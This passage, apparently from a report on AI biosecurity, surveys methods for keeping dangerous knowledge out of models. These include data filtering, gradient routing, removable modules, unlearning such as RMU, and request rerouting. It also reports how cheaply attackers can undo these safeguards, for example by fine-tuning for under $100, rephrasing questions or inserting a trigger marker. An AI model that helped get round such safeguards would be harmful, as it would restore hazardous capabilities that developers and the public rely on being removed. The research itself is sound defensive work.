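Maiwald and colleagues also measured the cost of undoing the filter. Training the viral knowledge back into their largest model took at most about 20 hours on one H100, a standard AI chip, or just under $80. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a real obstacle for much larger models. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) greatly narrowed Evo 2's gap in predicting mutations in human viruses with 28.9 hours on the same kind of chip, or about $116 at the price Maiwald and colleagues assume.

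The computing needed to undo filtering is cheap for language models too. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable text. Getting that text may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and those cover only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Protein models lack the protection of scarce data because most of the relevant sequences are already public.

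The low price also makes the loss to medicine smaller than it first appears. A gene-therapy laboratory can undo the filter for $80, just as an attacker can, and get a model that is about as good on viral proteins as the unfiltered one and only slightly worse on others. A filter that cost $10 million to undo would protect people far better, but it would also put this kind of work beyond most university laboratories. Even a filter that is cheap to undo may still stop some attackers, because many lack the skills of a laboratory that already trains models.

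Controlling access to the data is one way to treat researchers and attackers differently. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed a plan to govern certain biological data the way hospitals govern sensitive health records. A vaccine team could then apply for the sequences it needs, while an attacker would find it harder to retrain a filtered model. The plan can't restrict sequences already on the open web, so it would mainly protect new discoveries.

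A developer can also control who has access to the model. Rathi and Radford propose giving the public a filtered version and approved users a fully capable one. The developer wouldn't have to train the second version from scratch, because it could train the filtered model further on the missing material. Other researchers hope to get both versions from a single training run by confining what the model learns from the dangerous material to parameters that the developer can delete.

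## Storing dangerous knowledge in removable parts of a model

An AI company may want to offer advanced virology knowledge only to a vetted biosecurity laboratory. If it controls what its models know by filtering the training data, it has to train two models, one with the virology papers and one without. With four sensitive subjects, covering every combination customers might need would take 2⁴ = 16 models, and training even one leading model is very expensive.

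Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a cheaper plan, in which the company trains one model that stores each sensitive subject in its own compartment, a known set of parameters. The company then deletes the virology compartment from the version most people use and keeps it in the laboratory's version.

Ordinary training doesn't sort knowledge this way. Each step can change all the parameters, so what the model learns about viruses spreads through the same parameters as everything else it learns.

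### Choosing where a model learns

Gradient routing lets a developer choose which parameters each piece of training data can change. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues first tried it on a small network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraws them. Pictures of 0 to 4 could change only how the network produced the first 16 numbers, and pictures of 5 to 9 only how it produced the last 16. They then trained another network to redraw digits from the last 16 numbers alone. It could redraw 5 to 9, but it drew almost the same shape for every digit from 0 to 4.

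Cloud and colleagues also found that labeling a narrow part of a subject can affect where a model stores related knowledge. In a language model with 303 million parameters, they confined what the model learned from predicting the word "California" to the parameters that fed one internal number. That number also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although the researchers had not restricted learning from those words. They call this effect absorption. It could help with safety because no classifier finds every dangerous document, and a model still learns from the ones a data filter misses.

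### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a version of gradient routing called selective gradient masking. They used it to remove knowledge of biology, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia.

A language model of this kind is a stack of blocks. Each block contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and hidden units, which process it. In every block, Shilov and colleagues set aside one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units for biology. Each training step then differed according to the label of the text.

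| Label | Parameters the model uses to predict the text | Parameters the training step can change |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | All | Biology parameters only |
| Not biology | All except the biology parameters | All except the biology parameters |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

On biology text, the model can still use its general parameters, so the biology parameters don't also have to learn English. On text that is definitely not about biology, the model trains without the biology parameters, which prepares it to work after they are deleted. On unlabelled text, training proceeds as usual. Once training ends, the developer sets every biology parameter to zero.

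Wikipedia's own topic classifier labelled 3.7% of the text as biology. Shilov and colleagues labelled a random tenth of the remaining text as non-biology and left the rest unlabelled, because an article on another topic can still contain some biology.

Cloud and colleagues' original version blocked the error signal partway through the network, which also distorted the changes to other parameters. Selective gradient masking calculates all the changes normally and then discards the unwanted ones. In the Wikipedia test, a model trained with the original version ended up performing about as well as a model trained on filtered data had a fifth of the way through training. Much of the original version's performance loss therefore came from its design.

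### Why unlabelled text tends to settle in the right place

Training changes parameters only to the extent that the model's predictions are wrong. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, an online post, describes the designated parameters as a path of least resistance. If they already hold a fact, the model can use it to predict the text of an unlabelled article, so training does little to store a second copy in the other parameters.

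New facts can also end up in the removable part, as a toy model shows. Its prediction is the sum *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are how strongly a biology unit and a general unit respond to a text, and training adjusts *w*₁ and *w*₂. If the prediction is wrong by *e*, a training step changes each *w* in proportion to *e* times its *x*, so each unit's share of the correction is proportional to *x*². Once labelled articles have made the biology unit respond to biology three times as strongly as the general unit, the biology unit stores nine tenths of what the model learns from an unlabelled biology article, and deleting the unit removes that share.

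Shilov and colleagues found signs of this in a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, where the goal was to remove the model's knowledge of Spanish. With all restrictions lifted, Spanish text changed the Spanish parameters much more than English text did. But the general parameters changed by similar amounts on both languages, so the size of the changes can't fully explain why those parameters stored so little Spanish. The researchers suspect that the direction of the changes matters too.

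When the researchers left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, or about 144 million tokens, the model after deletion was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. By that measure, less than 1% of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the general parameters. With a filter the figure is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But Spanish is easy to isolate because most of its words differ from English ones, whereas dangerous virology uses the same words as harmless virology.

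### Masking compared with filtering

Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia to compare masking with two data filters. The weak filter removed articles labelled as biology. The strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry, and the earth and environment.

They converted each model's prediction error into an amount of computing. Ordinary training with computing *C* gives an error of about α*C*^(−β), where α and β are constants fitted to models of several sizes, so each error corresponds to a value of *C*. The table gives that value as a share of a full training run. A figure of 5% means that an ordinary model would reach the same error with a twentieth of the computing.

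| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| Selective gradient masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |

Masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter and kept much more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter did. On general knowledge, the masked model did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 5% less computing. The filtered models scored above 100% on this measure because the researchers kept the length of training fixed, so those models got extra practice on the remaining articles.

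It is less clear whether masking beats the weak filter. Masking lowers biology from 5% to 1%, but it also lowers the related subjects from 93% to 62%, a loss that would outweigh the gain for a doctor. Shilov and colleagues argue for masking by comparing models with equal related knowledge, including models partway through training, and in that comparison masking removes more biology. Like Rathi and Radford, they worry that a much larger model could learn a lot from the text a filter misses, but their own models were too small to test this.

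Masking was about as hard to undo as filtering. An attacker needed 350 steps of further training to restore the masked model's biology knowledge to a normal level, compared with 325 for the weak filter and 350 for the strict one.

### The version that keeps the knowledge

The biosecurity laboratory needs a compartment with good biology knowledge, and the main Wikipedia experiment didn't produce one. Even before deletion, the model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model 15% of the way through training. The strict separation had presumably kept biology training from improving the shared parameters, which the model relies on heavily in every subject.

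Shilov and colleagues then loosened the separation. They let biology text change some of the shared parameters and gave the compartment 256 hidden units per block instead of 64. The full version's biology performance rose from 15% to 70%. But the public version, which has the compartment deleted, also rose, from 1% to 12%, which is more than the weak filter left behind.

### A core and several modules

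Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method is called gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. It adds small groups of hidden units, the modules, to each block of a model, with one module per sensitive subject. The block's original hidden units form a larger core that is always on. With four subjects, this part of the block computes

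output = core(*x*) + *m*₁ module₁(*x*) + *m*₂ module₂(*x*) + *m*₃ module₃(*x*) + *m*₄ module₄(*x*)

where *x* is the input and each *m* is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. A choice of which modules to leave on is a capability profile. The biosecurity laboratory's profile might be the core plus virology, and the public's the core alone.

During training on a virology text, the model predicts with both the core and the virology module. The training step always changes the module, but it changes the core only some of the time. On general text, the core always changes, and the developer sometimes switches on a random module as well, so that the core works with or without it. This practice needs to be moderate. In a test on children's stories, a model that never had it scored 98% on general stories with every module off but 87% with one on. A model that always trained with a module on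 fell to 79% when the modules were off. (These percentages are compute ratios, which compare a model with an ordinary one in much the same way as Shilov and colleagues' measure.)

The stories came from a collection of two million on 48 topics. Four of those topics, including alien encounters, got their own modules. Roland and colleagues gave the model the opening of a story in which a boy named Samuel hears a strange whirring before dawn. In the model's continuations, Samuel found a small, glowing alien in his yard when the alien module was on, and saw tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

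A more realistic test trained an 800-million-parameter model on about 16 billion tokens of web pages, computer code and general scientific papers. The training data also included about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as effectively as filtering would have, and general performance stayed close to an ordinary model's. With its module on, virology reached about 98%. Filtering needed five training runs to produce the five profiles tested, while GRAM needed only as much computing as one run.

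The researchers repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. With the virology module switched off, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on virology. Roland and colleagues caution that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones. A large public model could therefore be more dangerous than a small one, even though the removal worked better in the large model.

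A simpler method did about as well as GRAM in the main test. It trains a model on filtered data, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on for each sensitive subject. But switching on all four add-ons at once made the model worse at every subject, whereas GRAM's modules worked well together.

GRAM's clearest advantage came when Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels. The filtered model reached 85% on the removed subjects, because it had learned them from unlabelled text, while GRAM reached only 60%. The researchers hid those labels at random, but a real classifier is most likely to miss dangerous text that looks ordinary. GRAM may also be less likely to store what it learns from such text in the right module.

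### Competence against separation

The developer has to decide how often sensitive text may change the core. Roland and colleagues call this probability the auxiliary spread. At 0, only the module learns from the text, and at 1 the core always learns from it too. They trained models on the children's stories with different values of auxiliary spread, then briefly trained each model on the removed topics to test how easily an attacker could undo the removal.

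| Auxiliary spread | General stories | Topics switched on | Topics switched off | Switched off, after an attacker's retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 88% | 69% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 94% | 95% | 77% | 86% |
| 1 | 97% | 104% | 89% | 97% |
| (Separate filtered models) | 96% | 96% | 78% | 87% |

Raising the spread makes the model better at everything, including the topics the developer wants to remove. Every setting in the table that improves the version with access also improves the version without it. A spread of 0.3 nearly matches the result of training separate filtered models, which is what the method was designed to do.

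Even the filtered models, which were trained without any stories written for the removed topics, scored 78% on those topics. Writing about aliens mostly requires general storytelling skill, which neither method removes.

### How much coupling remains

Safeguards make a model less useful partly because everyone gets the same model. Removable modules can avoid that part of the loss, because one training run can produce a version with the dangerous knowledge for vaccine researchers and a version without it for the public.

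The virology module, though, still mixes useful and dangerous knowledge. A doctor who has an unusual case but no access gets the same public version as an attacker. Deciding who gets access is a separate problem that the developer still has to solve. The public may also lose more than virology. The Wikipedia experiment suggests this, because performance fell in medicine and chemistry.

Partial access is technically possible. When Roland and colleagues multiplied a module's output by a number between 0 and 1, the model's ability in that subject rose smoothly with the number, and its general ability stayed the same. But a half-strength virology module would be worth offering only if vaccine work needed less virology than weapons work, which there is no obvious reason to expect.

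Deleting a module may also fail to remove a dangerous capability if the model can reason its way to it from general facts. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from research papers on security, networks and operating systems, while the core learned from billions of tokens of ordinary code. Many security flaws are ordinary programming mistakes, so a model that programs very well might find them without having read those papers. Roland and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted text, so their results don't show whether deleting the module would hinder an attacker. Anthropic acknowledges that some capabilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

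Shilov and colleagues expect masked models to share another weakness of filtered ones, which is that a user can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. A reply in *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, a discussion on LessWrong, argues that removal would still help, because the developer of a closed model can watch for such material in the prompt and the attacker needs more computing to work everything out again. With an open-weight model, the extra computing would be the only remaining obstacle.

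Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, nevertheless mentioned this research in July 2026 as a possibly promising way to make open-weight models safer. A developer could delete the modules before publishing the parameters. Anthropic hasn't used GRAM in any Claude model and isn't sure it ever will. Nobody yet knows whether the separation survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

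The developer also has to choose the subjects before training begins. If gene therapy and dangerous viruses share a module, a gene therapist can't have access to one without the other. Separate modules might help. GRAM still worked with as many as 20 story topics, although knowledge of the removed topics came back somewhat when the same amount of text was divided among more modules. A developer who discovers a new danger after training, or who trained the model in the ordinary way, has no module to delete and has to try to remove the knowledge from the finished model.

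## Unlearning after training

A developer who wants to remove a trained model's knowledge of virology could delete the virology papers from the training data and retrain from scratch, but this is usually far too expensive for a leading model. Machine unlearning is an attempt to get the same result by adjusting the existing model. Researchers first wanted it for privacy, so that a company could honour a request to delete someone's data after a model had learned from it.

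### What counts as unlearning

Let *D* be the training data and the forget set *F* be the part whose influence the developer wants to remove. The retain set *R* is the rest of the data. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines unlearning by comparison with a model trained only on *R*. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the texts, so repeating it on the same data gives a slightly different model each time. Unlearning is exact if it produces every possible model with the same probability as training on *R* would. Developers can rarely achieve this with a large model, so most researchers accept an approximate version, in which the two sets of probabilities differ by no more than a tolerance τ.

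The retrained model remains the standard even when its behaviour is unwelcome. If *F* is one newspaper article and ten articles in *R* report the same fact, the retrained model can still state that fact. The unlearned model should therefore be able to state it too, which is sensible in a copyright dispute over the one article but bad if the fact is a step in making a nerve agent.

In practice, most methods train the model a little further to lower a combined loss:

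total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss is low when the model does badly on the forget set, and the retain loss is low when the model still does well on the retain set. A larger λ protects useful knowledge more strongly but makes dangerous knowledge harder to remove. The simplest forget loss is the ordinary prediction error with its sign reversed. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) warn that using this loss tends to disrupt unrelated knowledge, which is why developers add the retain loss.

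The retain loss can't always prevent the damage. Suppose the strength of a model's answer to a dangerous question is *w*·*f*, and to a harmless question *w*·*r*, where *w* holds the parameters and *f* and *r* are directions of length one with overlap *c* = *f*·*r*. The smallest change that weakens the dangerous answer by 1 is to subtract *f* from *w*, which also weakens the harmless answer by *c*. The developer can fully protect the harmless answer by changing *w* only in directions perpendicular to *r*, but that change has to be 1/√(1 − *c*²) times as large. This is 1.67 times for an overlap of 0.8 and about 7 times for 0.99, and a larger change is more likely to disturb something else. When *c* is 1, the two directions are the same, so any change that weakens the dangerous answer weakens the harmless one equally.

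The overlap represents entanglement, the degree to which a model uses the same internal structure for the knowledge to be removed and the knowledge to be kept. Some entanglement may come from the subjects themselves, and some from how a particular model happened to learn them.

### Representation misdirection

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of the best-known methods, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), along with the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge. RMU changes the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next.

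Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, applied RMU to models with 16 layers, and their settings make a convenient example. The developer chooses a layer, here layer 7, and generates a random direction *u* of length one, which stays fixed from then on. Multiplying *u* by 20 gives the target. The developer also keeps a frozen copy of the original model. Each training step then uses some texts from the forget set and some from the retain set, and calculates two losses:

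forget loss = average of ‖*h* − 20*u*‖² over the forget texts

retain loss = average of ‖*h* − *h*₀‖² over the retain texts

Here *h* is the representation at layer 7 in the model being modified, and *h*₀ is the representation of the same text in the frozen copy. The step lowers the forget loss plus 100 times the retain loss and changes only the hidden units in layers 5, 6 and 7. After enough steps, texts about the dangerous subject all produce nearly the same meaningless representation at layer 7, so the later layers receive little usable information. Other texts produce almost the same representation as before.

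Barez and colleagues note that RMU can fail when a harmful text's own representation is longer than the random target. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes an adaptive version that scales the target to the length of the original representation. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises methods like RMU for disturbing all features of a representation alike, when dangerous and harmless knowledge may share some of them.

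RMU may not remove much knowledge. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that much of its effect comes from noise that the model adds when it detects a harmful context. If so, the model still recognises the dangerous subject, and RMU mostly stops it from using its knowledge of that subject.

Li and colleagues accept that unlearning "inherently reduces model capabilities" and may hurt defenders as much as attackers, especially in cybersecurity. They want the model to keep general biology but lose expert virology, because they think weapons work depends on the expert knowledge. They deliberately remove some useful knowledge. They acknowledge that research on viral carriers helps gene therapy, but judge that wide public access to it has little value and could do real harm. To help researchers, they propose giving approved users the original model.

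### When the forget set built something useful

A forget set, the data a model is meant to unlearn, can teach the model more than the facts in it. Suppose a company trains a model on worked solutions from a rival's AI, in breach of the rival's terms, and the model's score on new mathematics problems rises from 60% to 75%. The rival demands that the company make the model unlearn the solutions. If the company trains the model to refuse the original problems, the model appears to have forgotten the solutions, but it still scores 75% on new problems. True unlearning has to bring that score back down to 60%, because that is what a model retrained without the solutions would score.

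Yoon and colleagues use a case like this to argue that researchers apply the word "unlearning" too loosely. If the forget set helped build a wanted ability, a model that matches the retrained one must lose as much of that ability as the retrained model lacks. A method that keeps the extra 15 points may be very useful, but it is suppression or editing rather than unlearning. By this standard, the WMDP questions also measure suppression, because they test how badly a model answers in a dangerous subject without comparing it with a retrained model.

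One reply is that a model is safe enough if it never gives the dangerous answer, whatever remains inside it. Yoon and colleagues agree that this is often all a company needs, but they point out that rephrasing or translating the question often brings the answer back. Another reply is that nobody can retrain a leading model just for comparison. Yoon and colleagues suggest using the best available substitute, such as a smaller model trained both ways, or else dropping the claim of unlearning.

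The dispute is partly about terminology, but the definition matters for safety. Exact unlearning can't preserve any more usefulness than filtering the same texts out of the training data, because filtering produces the retrained model directly. Any wanted ability that depended on those texts is lost either way. A developer who wants to keep the ability and remove only the danger therefore needs suppression that lasts. So far, suppression usually doesn't last, since a small amount of further training, even on harmless and unrelated text, can bring the knowledge back, according to Barez and colleagues.

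### Harmful abilities from harmless knowledge

Barez and colleagues also argue that a developer may be unable to find the right forget set. They distinguish knowledge, such as a particular fact, from a capability, which comes from combining many pieces of knowledge. A model that has unlearned every attack program in its training data might still write a new one by combining basic programming concepts.

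Suppose an attack requires facts *a*, *b* and *c*, each of which also has an ordinary use. A sufficiently capable model that knows all three can put them together. Removing *b* prevents the attack, but also the ordinary work that needs *b*. A more precise unlearning method wouldn't help, because the attack relies on facts that are part of a normal education.

The argument fails if the attack also needs a fact with almost no ordinary use. Li and colleagues relied on this possibility when they wrote their questions. They describe a cyberweapon as a combination of components, including a payload, a trigger and a way of spreading, and they chose questions about components that are mainly offensive. Removing knowledge of one such component could prevent the attack with little loss of ordinary usefulness, provided the model can't reconstruct it from what remains.

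That becomes harder to ensure as models get better at reasoning. Barez and colleagues suggest that a model that has lost one route for making a chemical might find another, but they don't measure how often this happens. The argument is probably weaker in biology than in cybersecurity, because some steps in biology depend on laboratory results that nobody could deduce from a textbook.

Removing knowledge can also make a model less safe. A coding assistant that has unlearned a type of security flaw may fail to notice that flaw in its own code. Developers will also rarely get the forget set right the first time. Each newly discovered danger calls for another round of unlearning on a model that earlier rounds have damaged.

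### A controlled test of entanglement

Researchers have long suspected that entanglement makes unlearning more damaging, but earlier studies varied only the data or the unlearning method. Wybitul and colleagues varied the model and held the data and methods fixed.

Wybitul and colleagues trained six models on English Wikipedia, each with 254 million parameters, and tried to keep biology separate from everything else to different degrees. They used selective gradient masking, which confines what a model learns about a subject to chosen parameters. One model had no masking, and the others had it for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. The researchers wanted only to control how entangled the subjects were, so they didn't delete the biology parameters afterwards.

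They then compared each model's internal representations of biology articles with those of other articles. By all three measures of separation, biology moved further from the rest as the share of masked training rose, with the largest jump between 40% and 60%. As a check, they compared two groups of articles that the masking had treated alike, one of them on subjects close to biology. These groups also moved apart, perhaps because articles on medicine and chemistry contain some unlabelled biology, but only a quarter to a third as much.

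Next they applied three unlearning methods to every model, with four to six settings per method and five runs per setting. They compared the damage to other knowledge when the prediction error on biology had risen by 0.4, which means that a model gives a typical correct word about two thirds of the probability it gave before.

| Unlearning method | How it works | Damage to unrelated knowledge in the most separated models, relative to the ordinary model | Damage to medicine, chemistry and environment |
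|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Raises the error on biology, above all for words the model predicts confidently | About a quarter | About a quarter |
| Weight divergence regularisation | Trains on other subjects while pushing the parameters away from their old values | About 77% | Slightly lower |
| RMU | Steers biology representations towards a random target | About a quarter | No clear difference |

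The damage was therefore about 4 times lower for two methods and 1.3 times lower for the third. Every model was trained on the same articles and went through the same unlearning, so the difference must come from how the models were trained. Separating biology from other subjects during training could not have helped if they were inseparable. For two of the methods, training the ordinary model differently would have avoided about three quarters of the damage.

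The evidence is less clear for some comparisons. The results for weight divergence regularisation overlapped within their margins of error. RMU did little damage to unrelated knowledge in any of the models, about a hundredth as much as weight divergence regularisation, so a fourfold reduction hardly matters in practice. The measures of entanglement also don't explain why, under RMU, the model with only 20% masked training did about as well as the most separated ones.

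Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed the models in other ways besides reducing entanglement. For example, it may have affected how much biology they knew. In Shilov and colleagues' earlier experiment, which had nearly the same design, strict separation left the full model much weaker at biology than ordinary training did. Wybitul and colleagues measured each model against its own starting point, but some of the harm that masking avoided during unlearning may still have happened earlier, if the model never learned some biology well.

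Results from small models trained on Wikipedia also can't establish whether the same approach would separate vaccine work from weapons work. The experiment separated biology from subjects like history and geography, which share little with it, whereas vaccine designers and attackers need many of the same facts. The models were too weak to rebuild a missing ability by reasoning, so the experiment doesn't test the argument about composed knowledge either. It also leaves open whether knowledge is more or less entangled in larger models trained on far more varied text.

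### Protecting the nearest neighbours

Unlearning tends to damage related knowledge more than unrelated knowledge. *PreUnlearn* (2026) reports that the effect is strongest on the forget set, weaker on other knowledge in the same field, and weakest, but still present, in distant fields. An average over all retained knowledge can hide the damage to related knowledge.

In *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) used a program that sorts photographs into 20 broad groups. They tried to make it stop recognising aquarium fish as fish while still recognising four other kinds of fish. With an earlier method called DELETE, accuracy on new photographs fell from 90% to 0.7% for aquarium fish, but it also fell from 80% to 2.8% for the other fish. The average over all 99 retained categories fell only from 85% to about 79%.

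Cheng and colleagues' own method works in two stages. The first makes the program forget aquarium fish while holding its error steady on everything except fish. The second restores its ability to recognise the other fish, removing the part of each training step that would change the average error on aquarium fish or on the distant categories. Some aquarium fish still became recognisable again while the error on others rose, which kept the average constant, so the researchers also held the spread of errors steady. Accuracy ended at 2.3% on aquarium fish and 78.2% on the other fish, so nearly all of DELETE's damage to the other fish was avoidable.

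The method did less well when the two groups were more alike, as with photographs of faces that differed only in apparent age or in whether the person wore glasses. Accuracy fell from 81% to 25% on the faces to forget and from 90% to 75% on the similar faces to keep. Every photograph also had a label, so the method could use exact information about what to protect. A developer of a language model would need a similar collection of harmless texts closely related to the dangerous ones.

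### Marking dangerous knowledge

*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) describes token inoculation, which, unlike RMU, keeps the dangerous knowledge in the model. The method ties that knowledge to a special marker that ordinary users can't supply.

The developer first scores every sentence in a collection of hazardous biology papers by how closely its wording resembles dangerous work. The developer puts the marker in front of sentences that score above a threshold, about 40% of them, and trains the model on the marked papers. The developer then fine-tunes the model on 2,000 hazardous questions, training it to give the hazardous answer when the marker precedes the answer and to refuse some of the same questions when there is no marker. The marker is absent in public use, so the model should refuse dangerous questions and answer the rest.

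Lee and colleagues compared this with plain refusal training, RMU and two preference-training methods, DPO and NPO. DPO teaches the model to prefer a refusal to the hazardous answer, and NPO makes the hazardous answer less likely. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. The general score covers biology, virology and subjects outside science. The combined score balances the share of accuracy removed on hazardous questions against the share kept on virology questions, and a perfect score is 1.

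| Method | Hazardous questions answered correctly | General score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% | – |
| Token inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% | 0.83 |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% | 0.69 |
| DPO | 37.5% | 44.9% | 0.54 |
| NPO | 44.8% | 50.3% | 0.51 |
| Plain refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% | 0.42 |

Random guessing scores 25%, and a model can score lower only because refusals count as wrong. RMU had already reduced the model to guessing. RMU's results on hazardous and general questions are closer to token inoculation's than the combined scores suggest, so most of the difference must come from virology.

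The advantage is clearer when the model writes its own answers. With token inoculation, it answered 29.5% of virology questions correctly, compared with 24.7% after RMU and 34.3% for the original model. After RMU, the model rarely refused but mostly gave wrong answers, and 13.8% of its answers to hazardous questions still contained details that at least one of three AI judges considered useful for causing harm. That share was 6.9% with token inoculation and 3.5% with plain refusal training, which made the model refuse nearly half of the virology questions. With token inoculation, the model still refused 30% of them, so much of the unwanted refusal remains. Results also varied between models, and Llama 3.1-8B kept only 78% of its general score while still answering 30.2% of the multiple-choice hazardous questions correctly.

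Lee and colleagues think the method works because a model needs dangerous knowledge to recognise a dangerous question. To test this, they varied how many of the 2,000 hazardous answers used in fine-tuning were correct. Across 24 runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively (rank correlation 0.54). Rathi and Radford found that a model trained without medical words still learned to refuse medical questions well, but that model only had to tell medicine from other subjects. Telling a dangerous virology question from an ordinary one is a finer distinction and may well require knowing the answer.

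Token inoculation gives up the main advantage of unlearning, which is that a model can't output information it doesn't contain. It also depends on the developer keeping control of the marker. When users typed the marker into a question, the test model refused slightly more often. But someone who downloads the parameters could place the marker directly before the answer, so the method alone doesn't protect open-weight models.

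### Changing only what harmless work doesn't use

In *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, Ronchetti (2026) changes the model's parameters, but only in directions perpendicular to those that harmless work depends on. The harmless examples come from *ConceptGuard* (2026), a benchmark that pairs harmful and benign uses of the same concept. One question in a pair might be about checking a security patch, and the other about exploiting the flaw it fixes.

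The method runs 2,076 benign questions through the model and finds the directions that account for 95% of the variation in its internal representations. It then removes the part of each parameter change that would act on these directions, much as Sun and colleagues did in safety training. The remaining changes don't affect how the model processes a representation that lies entirely within these directions. In the layers that Ronchetti changed, the benign directions took up only 8% of the available dimensions, which seems to leave plenty of room for unlearning.

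However, the results on four small models were disappointing. Each cell gives the figure before and after applying the version of the method that retrains the model.

| Model | Hazardous cybersecurity questions answered correctly | General knowledge | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% | 22.5% → 3.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% | 30.6% → 23.3% |
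| SmolLM3-3B | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% | 98.8% → 99.6% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% | 78.0% → 66.9% |

Qwen refused harmful requests much more often but lost almost none of its hazardous knowledge. SmolLM3 almost never refused them, before or after. Only Granite lost much hazardous knowledge, and its general knowledge also fell by 20 percentage points. Protecting more of the benign directions in Granite restored about half of the lost general knowledge, but also about half of the lost hazardous knowledge.

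All four models still complied with at least 99.8% of the benign questions. That figure counts any attempt to answer, right or wrong, so it could stay near 100% even as Granite's knowledge collapsed. Ronchetti compared the method with unconstrained retraining on one model but not with the older RMU method, so it is unclear whether the constraint works better than RMU.

Ronchetti acknowledges that the method mainly steers models towards refusing and doesn't erase the facts. An attacker who has already narrowed a problem to a few possibilities could still ask the model to pick the right one.

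## Blocking requests and verifying who asks

A company that runs a model on its own servers can leave dangerous knowledge in it and decide whether to answer each request. Anthropic took this approach with Claude Fable 5, which it launched in June 2026. The model was very good at biology, but at first the public could hardly use that ability because Anthropic sent almost every biology question to a weaker model.

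### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Fable 5 was for everyone, while Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of vetted organisations. Anthropic explained at the launch that its classifiers detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. When a classifier detects such a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead and the user gets a notice. The user loses less with this "fallback", as Anthropic calls it, than with a refusal, because Opus 4.8 is also a capable model.

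Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. The company said it blocked more because well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research outside that set, and because the new models had become better at practical scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the shell of AAV, a virus used in gene therapy. The same skill could help somebody design a dangerous virus. Models in Fable 5's class, which Anthropic had not trained for the task, beat specialised protein models.

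Fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions overall, but they could still have occurred in nearly every session about biology. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers after they learned about the rerouting.

Three days after Fable 5 launched, the US government barred foreign nationals from using it. According to AInauten, a news site summarising an essay by Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier, Anthropic couldn't reliably tell American users from others, so it shut the model off for everybody. It later restored access.

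### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) sorts requests into clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless and clearly harmless. Anthropic wants its classifier to block the first two kinds. At launch, the classifier also blocked many requests that were very likely harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and used it because classifiers make mistakes and it judged that a missed request could contribute to a catastrophe.

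A hypothetical classifier shows how many harmless requests such a margin can block. It scores each request and blocks those above a threshold. The scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve, and the scores of requests it should block follow another of the same width but with a higher average.

| Distance between the two averages | Harmless requests blocked when it catches 99% of the others | Harmless requests blocked when it catches 99.9% |
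|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 25% | 54% |
| 5 standard deviations | 0.4% | 3% |

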